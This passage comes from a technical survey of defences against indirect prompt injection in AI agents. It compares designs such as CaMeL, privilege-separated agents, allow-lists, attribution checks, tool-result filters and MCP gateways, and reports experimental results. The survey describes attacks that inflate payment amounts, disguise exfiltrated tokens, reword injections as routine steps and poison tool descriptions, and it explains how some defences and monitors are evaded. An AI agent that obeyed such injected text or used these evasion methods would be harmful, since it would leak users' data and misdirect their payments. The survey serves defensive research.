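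A hostile tool can also misuse data that it receives as part of the plan. If `send_email` copies every message to the tool's author, the reference agent leaks the same messages, so comparing the agents reveals no difference. Dongol also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by an attacker, who could read private data in the query and choose what to return.

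### False summaries and corrupted data

Even when tools behave as described and labels are correct, an attack can change the content of a permitted message. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. The assistant sends the summary to the right person, and no tool call breaks the policy. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted as well, but then the assistant couldn't send any summaries of email from outsiders.

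A wrong number can cause more damage. Xiang and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a particular shop. The agent looks up the price online, where hostile text has inflated it. CaMeL's rule for AgentDojo's payment tool checks that the recipient came from the user but doesn't check where the amount came from, so the payment goes through. The same rule would block a legitimate request to pay a bill that contains the recipient's details.

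Labels also can't prevent the planner's own mistakes. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password without reading the transaction's description, which the harness had hidden because it was untrusted. The change complied with the policy because the agent had relied only on trusted data.

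Dongol's study doesn't cover attacks that cause harm without leaking anything, such as deleting the user's mail. FIDES can block a deletion triggered by untrusted text if the builder's policy requires a trusted decision for that tool.

### Plans that have to change

Xiang and colleagues object that fixed plans often fail when conditions change. Suppose a user asks for a chart of last week's sales. The plan calls a billing service at an address that no longer exists, and the error message gives a replacement. An agent that can't change its plan keeps calling the old address.

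The planner could include a branch for this error, but it can't anticipate every problem, and an attacker might be able to control which branch the agent takes. Fixing software is even harder to plan in advance, because each test result determines what to try next. The agent may also find it needs a log file its original permissions don't cover.

However, letting the agent revise its plan also lets outside text influence the plan. Xiang and colleagues propose using a model to judge the revisions. The harness would give this model a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change, such as replacing the old billing address with the new one. The model would not see the error message or any web page, and could only approve or reject the change.

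One proposal is to have a model predict, before the agent opens a page, whether that kind of page should contain instructions. The harness would then reject any unexpected instructions. In a related proposal, a model writes a small program that takes a company's revenue from one cell of a table and ignores the surrounding text.

These measures give no formal guarantee, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. They are meant to make simple attacks fail and sophisticated ones take more effort. An attacker could still supply a plausible address for the new billing service, and the judging model might approve it. The paper reports no experiments, so it's unclear how often that would happen.

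FIDES already allows a more limited kind of flexibility. Its planner can query the quarantined model about whether an email contains a meeting request, and the harness can restrict the answer to yes or no. A policy can then let this one bit of untrusted information affect the next step. A hostile email could make the agent create a meeting with false details, but a yes-or-no answer couldn't carry an instruction to send the bank letters.

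### Chrome's critic and origin limits

The agent in Google's Chrome browser uses related ideas without a proof. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) credits the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Unlike the planners in those designs, Chrome's planner reads untrusted web pages directly.

Chrome has a critic, a second model that doesn't read the untrusted pages. Chrome's later guide for agent builders recommends this kind of critic. When the critic vetoes an action, the planner can try something else or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

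Chrome's design also limits which origins (roughly, website addresses) the agent can use. For each task, the browser keeps one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of those where it may also click and type. A gating function that doesn't see web content must approve each addition. If an attack takes control of the planner, these lists limit where it can send data. The first version tracked only the origins where the agent could act. Ordinary code also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private data.

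The critic is also a language model, so it could wrongly approve an attack. The origin lists don't depend on the critic recognizing each bad action, but they can't separate a hostile email from the Send button on the same webmail site. The remaining protections there include the critic, a classifier that looks for hostile instructions, and a request for the user's confirmation. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before it sends a message.

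## Experiments that change the agent's structure and permissions

Designs with proofs usually need a custom interpreter or accurate labels on all returned data. It is easier to divide an existing agent into two, restrict where it can send data, or add a check before each tool call. The experiments in this section test these changes with tools that work correctly, so any improvement comes from the agent's design.

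### Separate agents for reading and sending

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system has only the permissions its job requires. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) applies this principle to a mail assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The assistant summarizes emails or answers questions about them, and the attacks are designed to make it send an unauthorized message.

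The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, an earlier Microsoft competition. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different attacks that had succeeded there and tried them on a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Only 649 (2.83%) worked. They attribute the low rate to better training, but the competitors had also written their attacks for older models.

They then ran the 649 successful attacks against three other designs:

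| Design | How it works | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent reads the emails and can send | 649 | 100% |
| Structured hand-over alone | One agent can still send, but puts the emails into a summary with fixed fields | 92 | 14.2% |
| Reader and actor | The reader can only store a summary, and the actor can send but never sees the emails | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | The reader's summary must also use the fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

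The paper reports that separating the reader from the actor gives a 323-fold improvement, which is 100% divided by 0.31%. The 100% results from selecting attacks that had already worked, so it is not the single agent's normal attack success rate.

Selection also exaggerates the improvement, because a model's answers vary and some of the 649 attacks would probably fail on a second try without any defence. Cheng and Tsao did not rerun the single agent to check. In the most extreme case, all 22,899 attacks would have the same 2.83% chance of working, and a rerun of the 649 would produce about 18 successes. The separation would then still be about nine times better than no defence, but the difference between 2 successes and 0 could easily be chance.

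The harness never gives the reader `send_email`, so no attack can make the reader send anything. The actor has less protection, because one of the fixed fields is a free-text summary of the email's body. With both measures in place, attack content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. The result of zero successful attacks therefore depends partly on GPT-5 mini not acting on that content, even though Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as independent of the model's behaviour. They did not test adaptive attacks or report utility.

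*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call to a separate worker agent. The main agent receives only return values that fit a declared format. In AgentDojo, this isolation alone held the attack success rate to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%. When there were no attacks, the full system completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent.

Isolation helps partly because hostile text in an ordinary agent's context can influence every later decision. In undefended tasks with four rounds of tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived in the first round and 5.9% of the time when they arrived in the third.

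### Reworded attacks and allowed destinations

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested an agent that summarizes a web page while holding a secret token, which it is told to send only to one trusted host. The agent makes a single decision, and its tools only record what it tries to do. This setup has all three ingredients of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Ten kinds of openly worded attack failed against GPT-4o in all 200 trials. The researchers then reworded one so that sending the token looked like a routine part of the task, such as adding a required signature. Two of the new wordings worked every time. An attacker who tried three paraphrases of the signature attack would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. However, thirteen attacks written from scratch around new pretexts all failed, so varying a working attack was much easier than inventing one.

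GPT-4o is an old model, and the other five models in the study were small, so these rates say little about current models. The comparison of defences is more useful. On Llama 3.1 8B, the reworded attacks had these success rates:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Web page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| List of allowed destinations | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

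The order of the first three results is uncertain because each comes from a single run, and two identical runs with GPT-4o differed by about 8 percentage points. SecAlign, the training method described earlier, did stop a conventional injection in all 20 trials, so its failure was probably not due to a faulty installation. Its developers had not trained it to protect secrets in an agent that calls tools.

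With an allow-list of destinations, ordinary code refuses any call to a host that is not on the list. No attack succeeded, but this is true by definition, since an attack counted as successful only if the token went to an untrusted host. The allow-list does show that such a check works regardless of how the attacker words the request.

Checks on the content are easier to evade than the allow-list. Rahman and Kim also tried a filter that searched outgoing data for the token. When the attack included a request for GPT-4o to disguise the token, for example by reversing it, the filter reduced the success rate only from 56.7% to 50.0%. An improved filter could undo the disguises it was designed for, but it missed a simple letter substitution every time. Disguising the token does not affect the allow-list, because the allow-list does not check the content.

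In the other successful design, the planner chooses the tool call without seeing the page, and the reader summarizes the page without having the token. Nine of its ten test summaries named the main subjects of a harmless page. This task suits the design because the planner needs no information from the page. The paper is also inconsistent about openly worded attacks, reporting both no leaks in 100 trials and one mistake by the planner.

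The mail assistant's allow-list could contain the user's contacts. This would stop the bank letters from reaching a stranger, but it would also block a reply to a new plumber. An attacker can still collect the data if the list includes a destination they can read, such as a website where new posts are public.

### Checking each call against the task

Many attacks misuse a tool that the user's task also needs, so restricting the agent to certain tools often isn't enough. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared this restriction with stricter rules. Their monitors are ordinary code that approves or refuses each tool call. The strictest monitor permits only the actions and arguments that the user's request authorizes, and it restricts where confidential data can go.

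They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks. Each defence faced 156 attack runs and 78 harmless runs per model:

| Defence | Successful attacks, 1.5B | Utility, 1.5B | Successful attacks, 7B | Utility, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
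| Simple argument checks | 10% | 73% | 21% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |

The monitors raised the smaller model's utility because they blocked its own mistakes. Without a defence, the model made unauthorized calls in 40% of the harmless runs.

Simple and hardened argument checks did about equally well because these attacks were static. An attacker who varies the arguments can get past the simple checks. For example, a check that only looks for `bank.example` at the start of a web address also accepts `bank.example.attacker.example`. When the researchers tested 33 harmful variations directly on the code, the tool allow-list accepted 27, the simple checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1.

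With the task-bound monitor in place, the models still tried to make the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs. Of 156 attacks on each model, the monitor let through 2 with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one (7B). All 14 involved the same task, in which the agent wrote a false pressure reading in a report it was allowed to write. If the runs were spread evenly over the tasks, this attack worked every time with the larger model. A monitor can check where a report goes, but it needs another source to check whether the pressure reading is correct.

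The rates on the other tasks are low partly because the monitor's permissions match the rules that the researchers used to score the attacks. In practice, someone has to write accurate permissions. In a simulation where the attacker fully controlled the model, leaving out about a fifth of the rules raised the average harm from 0.69 to 1.62 on a scale of 10.

The effect of the warning in the prompt was less predictable. In a preliminary test, the 1.5B model obeyed 20 of 144 attacks without the warning and 18 of 144 with it, no detectable difference. The researchers reconstructed these counts from printed percentages because they had not kept the raw log. In the main experiment, the warning again had almost no effect on the 1.5B model, but it reduced how often the 7B model obeyed from 86% to 55%. Builders therefore need to retest a warning after changing models.

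Neither model is close to the current frontier, and neither was tested against an adaptive attacker. Combining spotlighting with a detector stopped every attack on the 7B model, but the combination could fail against text written to fool the detector.

### Testing what caused a tool call

Another option is to leave the agent's permissions alone and test whether returned data caused a call. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do this in four steps:

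1. The model reads the tool results as usual and proposes a call.
2. Another model rewrites the results in neutral language. For example, "Forward the bank letters" becomes a statement that the email asks for the letters to be forwarded.
3. The agent's model receives the same request and the same history of calls, but with the rewritten results, and proposes its next call again.
4. The harness runs the original call if the same one appears again. If only the arguments differ, a third model judges whether the original still fits the user's request.

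Suppose the user asks for a summary of the week's mail and a hostile email makes the assistant propose `send_email`. After the rewriting, the email has less influence and the call probably disappears, in which case the harness blocks it. If the user had asked the assistant to email Anna, that call would probably appear both before and after the rewriting.

The agent still works from the original results because rewriting can remove useful details. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, utility was 70.6% with AttriGuard and 61.8% when the agent used only the rewritten text.

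AttriGuard stopped the static attacks on four models in AgentDojo. The researchers then ran adaptive attacks on 61 cases, using stronger rewriting. Four attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.6%) and six with Llama 3.3 70B (9.8%). The same kind of attack beat MELON, the defence that runs the agent twice, in 82% of cases on Gemini.

All the successful attacks got the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker only had to hint that the site had more information for the visit to seem like a reasonable part of the user's task. The same weakness would probably affect the plumber's invoice. If an attacker changed the account number, the rewriting would preserve the false number as a fact, and the payment would pass the test.

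The researchers excluded attacks that change only the agent's reply, as well as tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. AttriGuard made runs about three times as long. On travel tasks, which can need 18 tool calls, Llama's utility fell by roughly 20% because the second proposal often differed for harmless reasons.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, reduce the cost by testing only calls with serious effects, such as sending or writing. A smaller model estimates how much each piece of the context contributed to the call:

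influence of a piece = log(probability of the call with everything) − log(probability without that piece)

Suppose the agent calls `send_email` with a probability of 0.2. Without the user's request the probability would be 0.15, and without the stranger's email it would be 0.0001. Measured by the drop in the natural logarithm of the probability, the request's influence is about 0.3 and the email's is about 7.6. CausalArmor would remove suspected instructions from the email and have the agent choose again. It would also delete the agent's earlier reasoning from the context, because that reasoning may repeat the attacker's instruction.

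### Limits on combinations of permissions

The lethal trifecta suggests a simpler rule, that no session should have private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, extends this idea. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should be able to do at most two of the following in a session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. The third ability is broader than in the trifecta, so it also covers an assistant that can delete mail but not send it.

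Applied to some versions of the assistant, the rule would give these results:

| Assistant | Untrusted input | Private data | Can act | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail and can send | Yes | Yes | Yes | A stranger's email causes it to leak the bank letters |
| Reads all mail but can only summarize | Yes | Yes | No | The summary is false or leaves out a deadline |
| Reads only the user's own notes and can send | No | Yes | Yes | The model makes a mistake by itself |
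| Reads public web pages and posts on a forum | Yes | No | Yes | It posts the attacker's text in the user's name |

Only the first version breaks the rule, but the last can still do considerable damage. The rule limits what one successful attack can achieve, but some of the combinations it permits are still unsafe.

Builders also have to decide where one agent or session ends. In the OpenClaw experiment, the reader agent saw untrusted email but could not send messages, while the actor agent could send them but never saw the original email. Each appeared to satisfy the rule, but the reader's summaries often carried the attacker's text to the actor, which then had all three properties. The same problem arises if an agent saves notes from a hostile web page and a later session with access to private mail reads them. To apply the rule, the harness has to track where data came from as well as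 which tools each agent has.

The choice is difficult for a mail assistant because a mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers. The builder can remove `send_email`, restrict its recipients or ask the user to approve each message. Asking for approval preserves the most utility but depends on the user noticing an attack.

### Whether users read confirmation prompts

Evidence from older software suggests that many users don't read routine permission requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it, both in an online survey of 308 people and in a laboratory study of 25. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

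Warnings can work better when they interrupt the user and clearly describe a danger. In *Alice in Warningland*, a study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that Chrome users continued past about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, but only about a quarter of those about malware or phishing. Neither study involved AI agents. An agent's confirmation prompts may be more like the Android permissions than these browser warnings, because most of the prompts concern actions the user wants.

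Aljumaily and colleagues also studied human approval, but only with simulated reviewers. They assumed that a rested reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls and that this share falls with the workload and with repeated requests:

share caught = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

Here *L* is the average number of harmless requests per task, and *k* is the number of earlier attempts and requests. With *L* at 0.57, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful calls at first but only 36% after ten requests. The researchers chose these numbers, so the simulation shows what reviewer fatigue would cause but does not measure the fatigue itself.

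In the simulation, with approval but no monitor, a model under the attacker's control carried out a severe action in every run. It kept submitting requests until the reviewer missed a harmful call. Limiting the model to one request reduced the share of runs with a severe action to 17.3%. Ordinary code can enforce this limit, so it doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention.

User approval worked better behind the task-bound monitor, but only when the harness selected the right calls to show the user. Asking about the most severe actions had no further benefit, because the monitor had already blocked the unauthorized ones. The researchers then added taint tracking, which records whether a session has read untrusted data. Once a session had read such data, the user also had to approve less severe actions, such as writing a report. This reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 out of 10. If the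 tracking failed completely, harm rose back to 0.69 but no higher, because the monitor still worked.

Approval also works only if the user has the right information. A prompt that shows the recipient can help the user notice that the bank letters are going to a stranger. But if a hostile email has changed the account number on the plumber's invoice, the prompt would still show the expected recipient and amount, and the user would have to check the account number against another source.

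### Utility losses across designs

He and colleagues ran several defences on the same 92 AgentDojo tasks. The attack success rates are averages over four static attacks, and the running times were measured during one of them:

| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average time, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Utility, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11 seconds | 59.8% |
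| PIGuard, a detector | 34.8% | 0.9% | 7 seconds | 37.0% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165 seconds | 37.0% |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 3.4% | 103 seconds | 57.6% |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32 seconds | 54.3% |

IPIGuard plans the tool calls in advance but lets the agent use any reading tool during execution. This flexibility improves utility but also lets some attacks through. IPIGuard even had higher utility than the undefended Gemini agent, partly because planning stopped Gemini from pausing to ask the user for the time.

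CaMeL's loss of about 20 percentage points is larger than its developers found. According to figures cited by Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Different models and tasks may partly explain why the two evaluations found different losses. He and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own defence.

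The losses are larger in AgentDyn, where agents often need information or instructions from outside text. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested their own design on AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini. Without attacks, the undefended agent completed 46.7% of tasks and the agent with ROPE completed 36.7%. Three other systems that restrict tool calls or data completed fewer, with DRIFT at 18.3%, PFI at 15.0% and Progent at 6.7%. CaMeL again completed none. The attack success rate was 49.6% without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE.

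ROPE loses less utility because it doesn't fix the order of the agent's calls. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model reads the user's request and decides where each sensitive value may come from. In one AgentDyn task, Lily has emailed the user a link to a document, and the user wants the agent to send her a summary. ROPE let the agent take Lily's address from her authenticated email. DRIFT predicted her address from the request alone, got it wrong, and blocked the correct one. PFI hid the addresses from the agent, which then sent the summary to the user instead of Lily.

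ROPE fails when a legitimate value appears only in text that an attacker could have written. In another task, the user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number is printed only on the bill. ROPE refuses the payment even though there is no attack. It would refuse a false number for the same reason, since the number's origin doesn't show whether it is genuine.

Across both benchmarks and all the models tested, 51 static attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the agent's reply recommended the attacker's hotel, which required no tool call. In another 21, the agent put harmful text, such as a phishing link, in a message to someone the user had chosen. The other 7 involved a value that the user had let outside text determine entirely.

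Much of ROPE's advantage comes from information that the tools must supply. A mail tool has to report the authenticated sender instead of the name that appears in the message, and a bank tool has to keep protected account records separate from descriptions that strangers can write. Ma and colleagues assume that the tools work correctly and that no attacker can forge this information. If the mail tool reported a stranger's message as Lily's, ROPE could accept the stranger's address as hers.

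## Experiments that change the tools

In the experiments described so far, the agent received hostile text from tools that otherwise worked correctly. Researchers have also trimmed tool results to the data the agent needs, added tools with hostile descriptions, and changed the software that presents tools to the agent. Trimming results stops most static attacks, but it protects an agent that needs a short value much better than one that needs a whole message.

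### Returning only what the agent needs

To email Anna, the mail assistant needs only her address. A contacts tool might also return her phone number, a description and a comments field, and an attacker could have written in some of these fields. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) filter out the extra data in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*. Before each tool call, a model states what data it expects, what format the data should have and which values would make sense. An age, for example, should be between 0 and 120. After the call, the model extracts only the matching data, and the agent never reads the rest.

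When the agent needs a long text, extraction may leave the attack in it. A second module therefore shows the tool's result to the model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the module has the model delete the words that triggered the call.

The following results are for three open models on AgentDojo. The attack is the strongest of the three static attacks that Yu and colleagues tried:

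| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, parsing only | Utility, both modules | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 55% | 48% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 38% | 29% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 64% | 45% | 30% | 0.1% |

The two modules together stopped nearly every attack, but Qwen3 lost almost half its utility. Parsing alone reduced utility less, and the attack success rate averaged 1% to 2.3% across the three attacks, depending on the model. The paper's averages are a quarter lower because they include the runs without an attack, where the success rate is always zero.

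Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simpler filter called the Sanitizer. A model reads the user's request and each tool result, then deletes anything that looks like an injected instruction. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero and utility from 83.0% to 74.1%. They also tried a filter on outgoing calls, the Minimizer, which removes private data that the tool doesn't need. With the Minimizer alone, 18.2% of attacks still succeeded. Adding it to the Sanitizer, which had already reduced the attack success rate to zero, lowered utility to 58.4%.

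Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks' attacks are too weak for that zero to prove security, and they built a stronger sequence that ends with a model rewriting the attack to beat the defence. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) reports that this raised the Sanitizer's attack success rate to 30% in AgentDojo's Slack environment. Yu and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks, so their near-zero rates may also rise under such attacks.

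### Why a date is safer than a message

Suppose the user wants to know when the plumber's invoice is due. The assistant needs only a date, and ordinary code can reject any result that isn't a real date between 2000 and 2099 in the form YYYY-MM-DD. That leaves 36,525 possible values, and none of them is an instruction. A hostile email could still supply a false date and cause the user to pay late, but it couldn't use this field to make the assistant send the bank letters. Yu and colleagues have a model check the format, which is less reliable than code because the model reads the hostile text.

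A format gives less protection when the dangerous value fits it, as an attacker's email address fits the format for email addresses. Yu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor, while hostile text gives the attacker's address as the doctor's. The agent makes only the call the user asked for, but with the attacker's address, so their defence doesn't stop it.

A format check doesn't help when the user asks for a summary of the plumber's message, because almost any sentence could belong in it. The plumber might write, "Please confirm Tuesday's appointment." The user needs to know about this request, but the second module might delete it if it detects the model trying to send a confirmation. A more lenient module would keep the request, but would also keep some hostile requests that look just as ordinary.

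Yu and colleagues found that the second module often deleted harmless data, especially with models that reason more. Used alone, it reduced Qwen3's utility from 84% to 42%. Summarizing therefore requires the kind of text that is hardest to clean, and improving `search_emails` would not change that.

### The same filter in the server or in the harness

Both studies put their filters on the agent's side, between the tool and the model that acts. Much of that code could run in the tool server instead. Neither study compared the two locations, but moving a filter would change the information available to it and whose software has to work correctly.

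A filter in the harness can use the user's request. Yu and colleagues' parser starts from what the agent expects, and the Sanitizer reads the request itself. Giving the parser the whole conversation raised Qwen3's utility from 64% to 72% but lowered Llama's from 38% to 26%. A server could filter this way only if the agent sent it the request, which might contain private information that the server's operator has no other reason to receive.

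The server has a different advantage, because it holds the data before anyone turns it into text. A billing server can return the due date directly from its database and declare the field in an output schema, so no model has to search an invoice for it. It could also offer separate tools for the due date and the full message, so that a builder could give an agent only the first.

A harness filter covers every tool, including one from a malicious server, whose author would leave out a server-side filter. But a filter in an honest server protects every agent that connects to it, including those whose builders added no filter. This makes tool correctness more important, since an update that breaks the filter exposes all those agents at once, and an overly strict filter would remove useful text for all of them.

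### Hostile tool descriptions

Filters on tool results do nothing about tool poisoning, because the hostile description reaches the model before any tool runs. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested such attacks using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each test, they gave the model the server's genuine tools and one poisoned tool. The poisoned descriptions worked in three ways:

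- The tool imitates a common function, such as telling the time, and its description asks the model to do something harmful with another tool first.
- The tool looks like a background check, and its description makes a harmful action a requirement before unrelated work.
- The description adds a general rule that changes another tool's arguments, such as the recipient of every email.

In all three, the poisoned tool never has to run. If the mail assistant had a poisoned calculator, the harness could block every call to it and the attack could still succeed, because the harm comes from calls to the legitimate `send_email`. To prevent this, the harness would have to keep the calculator's description out of the model's context or restrict what `send_email` can do.

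Across 20 model settings, the mean attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases, but refusals understate the models' resistance, since a model could also ignore the hostile description and do what the user wanted. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The paper states a total of 1,348 cases, but its three categories add up to 1,497.

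According to Wang and colleagues, an effective tool description says when to act, what to do and why it is supposedly necessary. When they moved attack texts written for returned data into tool descriptions, almost none worked. They attribute this to the texts naming only an action, which gave the model no reason to perform it at any particular moment.

The program around the model also affects safety. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests four kinds of tool poisoning on seven MCP clients, all but one of them running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of the seven didn't check tool descriptions for hostile content before passing them to the model. Some approval dialogs showed a call's full arguments only if the user scrolled sideways, so a user could approve a call without noticing that it contained stolen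 data.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the same model was safer in some clients than in others, which shows that builders can reduce the risk of tool poisoning without changing the model or the tool. They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their experiment can't support that comparison because they hardly varied the model.

### Identical text in a description and in a result

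Sakib and colleagues placed the same attack text in a tool's description and in its results. Across 13 models, the text succeeded 37.5% of the time in results and 31.5% in descriptions, a much smaller difference than they found for individual models. The 31.5% rate is far above the near-zero rate that Wang and colleagues found for texts moved into descriptions. The studies used different models and attack texts, and a text that includes a reason to act immediately would probably work better in a description than a bare command would.

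Testing only one location can be misleading, as the results for GPT-5.4 show. The attack never succeeded against it through returned data in any of AgentDojo's four environments, but its success rate through descriptions ranged from 18.1% in banking to 40.5% in travel. Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash had attack success rates below 10% through returned data, and both had rates well above 10% through descriptions.

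Earlier tests of a model can help a builder choose which location to test next. The location that was riskier in three environments was also riskier in the fourth in 76.9% of cases. Choosing the location this way gave a measured attack success rate of 44.0%, compared with 37.5% when testing only returned data. With only 13 models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −1.5 to 18.2 percentage points.

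Sakib and colleagues also tested three defences with three models in the banking environment:

| Defence | Attack success rate, returned data | Attack success rate, description | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request helped only against attacks in returned data. Spotlighting hardly helped, and it marks tool results but not tool descriptions. The slight increases in the success of attacks through tool descriptions may be due to chance.

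The tool filter covered both locations because it withholds unneeded tools and their descriptions. But it cut utility by more than half, so the zeros are weak evidence of security, as with CaMeL on AgentDyn.

In both conditions, the text came from a tool that the attacker controlled. The findings are still relevant to the hostile email, because a model receives a tool's output in the same way whether or not the attacker controls the tool.

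### Gateways between agents and tools

Organizations with many agents often connect them to tool servers through an MCP gateway, a program that combines many servers behind one address. A flattened gateway puts every tool's description into the model's context. A hierarchical gateway gives the model a few tools for finding others, and the model loads their descriptions only as needed.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GATEWAYBENCH*, compared four flattened gateways with three hierarchical ones. They used two kinds of indirect attack. Tool injection puts the hostile instructions in a malicious tool, while environment injection puts them in content that the agent's tools return, as in the hostile email. These are the average results for two of the three agents tested, before the researchers added any irrelevant tools:

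| Agent | Gateways | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate, tool injection | Attack success rate, environment injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Agents SDK | Flattened | 87.2% | 53.9% | About 33% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Agents SDK | Hierarchical | 85.1% | About 31% | About 31% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | Flattened | 86.7% | 51.5% | About 23% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | Hierarchical | 71.8% | About 16% | About 15% |

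The rates for environment injection follow from the paper's overall rates and its split of 102 tool-injection tasks and 48 environment-injection tasks.

GPT-5.4 gives the fairest comparison because it completed about as many ordinary tasks with either kind of gateway. Hierarchical gateways reduced the success rate of tool injection by about 23 percentage points, but that of environment injection by only about 2. This is to be expected, because a gateway controls which tool descriptions the model reads, but once the model calls `search_emails`, the gateway passes on a stranger's message like any other.

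The comparison separates two risks that a single attack success rate would combine. With the same model, tasks and attacks, changing one component made the agent safer from hostile tools but barely affected its exposure to hostile content from working tools. A company that installs a hierarchical gateway therefore still needs another defence against hostile emails.

The results for GPT-5.1 are harder to interpret. With OpenClaw, the two kinds of gateway differed by about 8 percentage points on environment injection, or four of the 48 tasks, although Zheng and colleagues describe them as close. Agents with hierarchical gateways also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent couldn't find the right tools. The researchers give this explanation for GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's Agents SDK, which had a utility of only 47.5% with hierarchical gateways, and they warn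 against interpreting its low attack success rates as protection.

They also ran each test only once. A rate of one third measured on 48 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so they could have missed a modest effect on environment injection.

A hierarchical design doesn't guarantee much protection from hostile tools either. With GPT-5.4, tool injection succeeded about 20% of the time through a gateway called Bifrost, 33% through Strata and 41% through Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions unless the model requests the full text, which often hid the hostile part from the model. The differences between these gateways are about as large as the difference between the two designs.

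When there are many tools, agents read far fewer tokens with hierarchical gateways than with flattened ones. With 1,500 irrelevant tools added, GPT-5.4 read an average of 12,600 tokens per turn through hierarchical gateways and 233,300 through flattened ones. Its utility was also slightly higher with hierarchical gateways, at 85.6% versus 83.3%.

### A defence that relies on identity fields

SPILLWAY, the design by Lim and colleagues, uses the structure of tool results to protect the agent from hostile text. Before the agent sends anything or makes a payment, ordinary code checks the recipient. A recipient named in the user's request passes. Otherwise, the address normally has to come from an identity field in a read-only tool's result, such as an email's sender, and must not also appear in free text. Fixed rules allow a few other recipients that the user clearly pointed to.

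If the user asks the assistant to reply to the plumber, the reply goes out because the plumber's address is in the sender field. An address that a stranger typed into a message body doesn't qualify, however persuasive the message is. A fake "From:" line in the body doesn't change this, because the code reads the fields before the harness turns them into text for the model.

SPILLWAY also has a sanitizer, which uses fixed rules to remove text that looks like an instruction. A separate model can approve some refused calls, for instance when the user wants a report sent to an address in the meeting notes. This model never considers an address or account that was in the removed text. In a test without the sanitizer, it approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

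Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen3 models. None of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded in 2,847 cases, whereas an average of 30.5% succeeded without a defence. SPILLWAY lowered average utility without attacks from 54.0% to 52.2%. ROPE, which also checks where values come from, had an average utility of 39.5% without attacks when the agent's own model decided which sources to allow.

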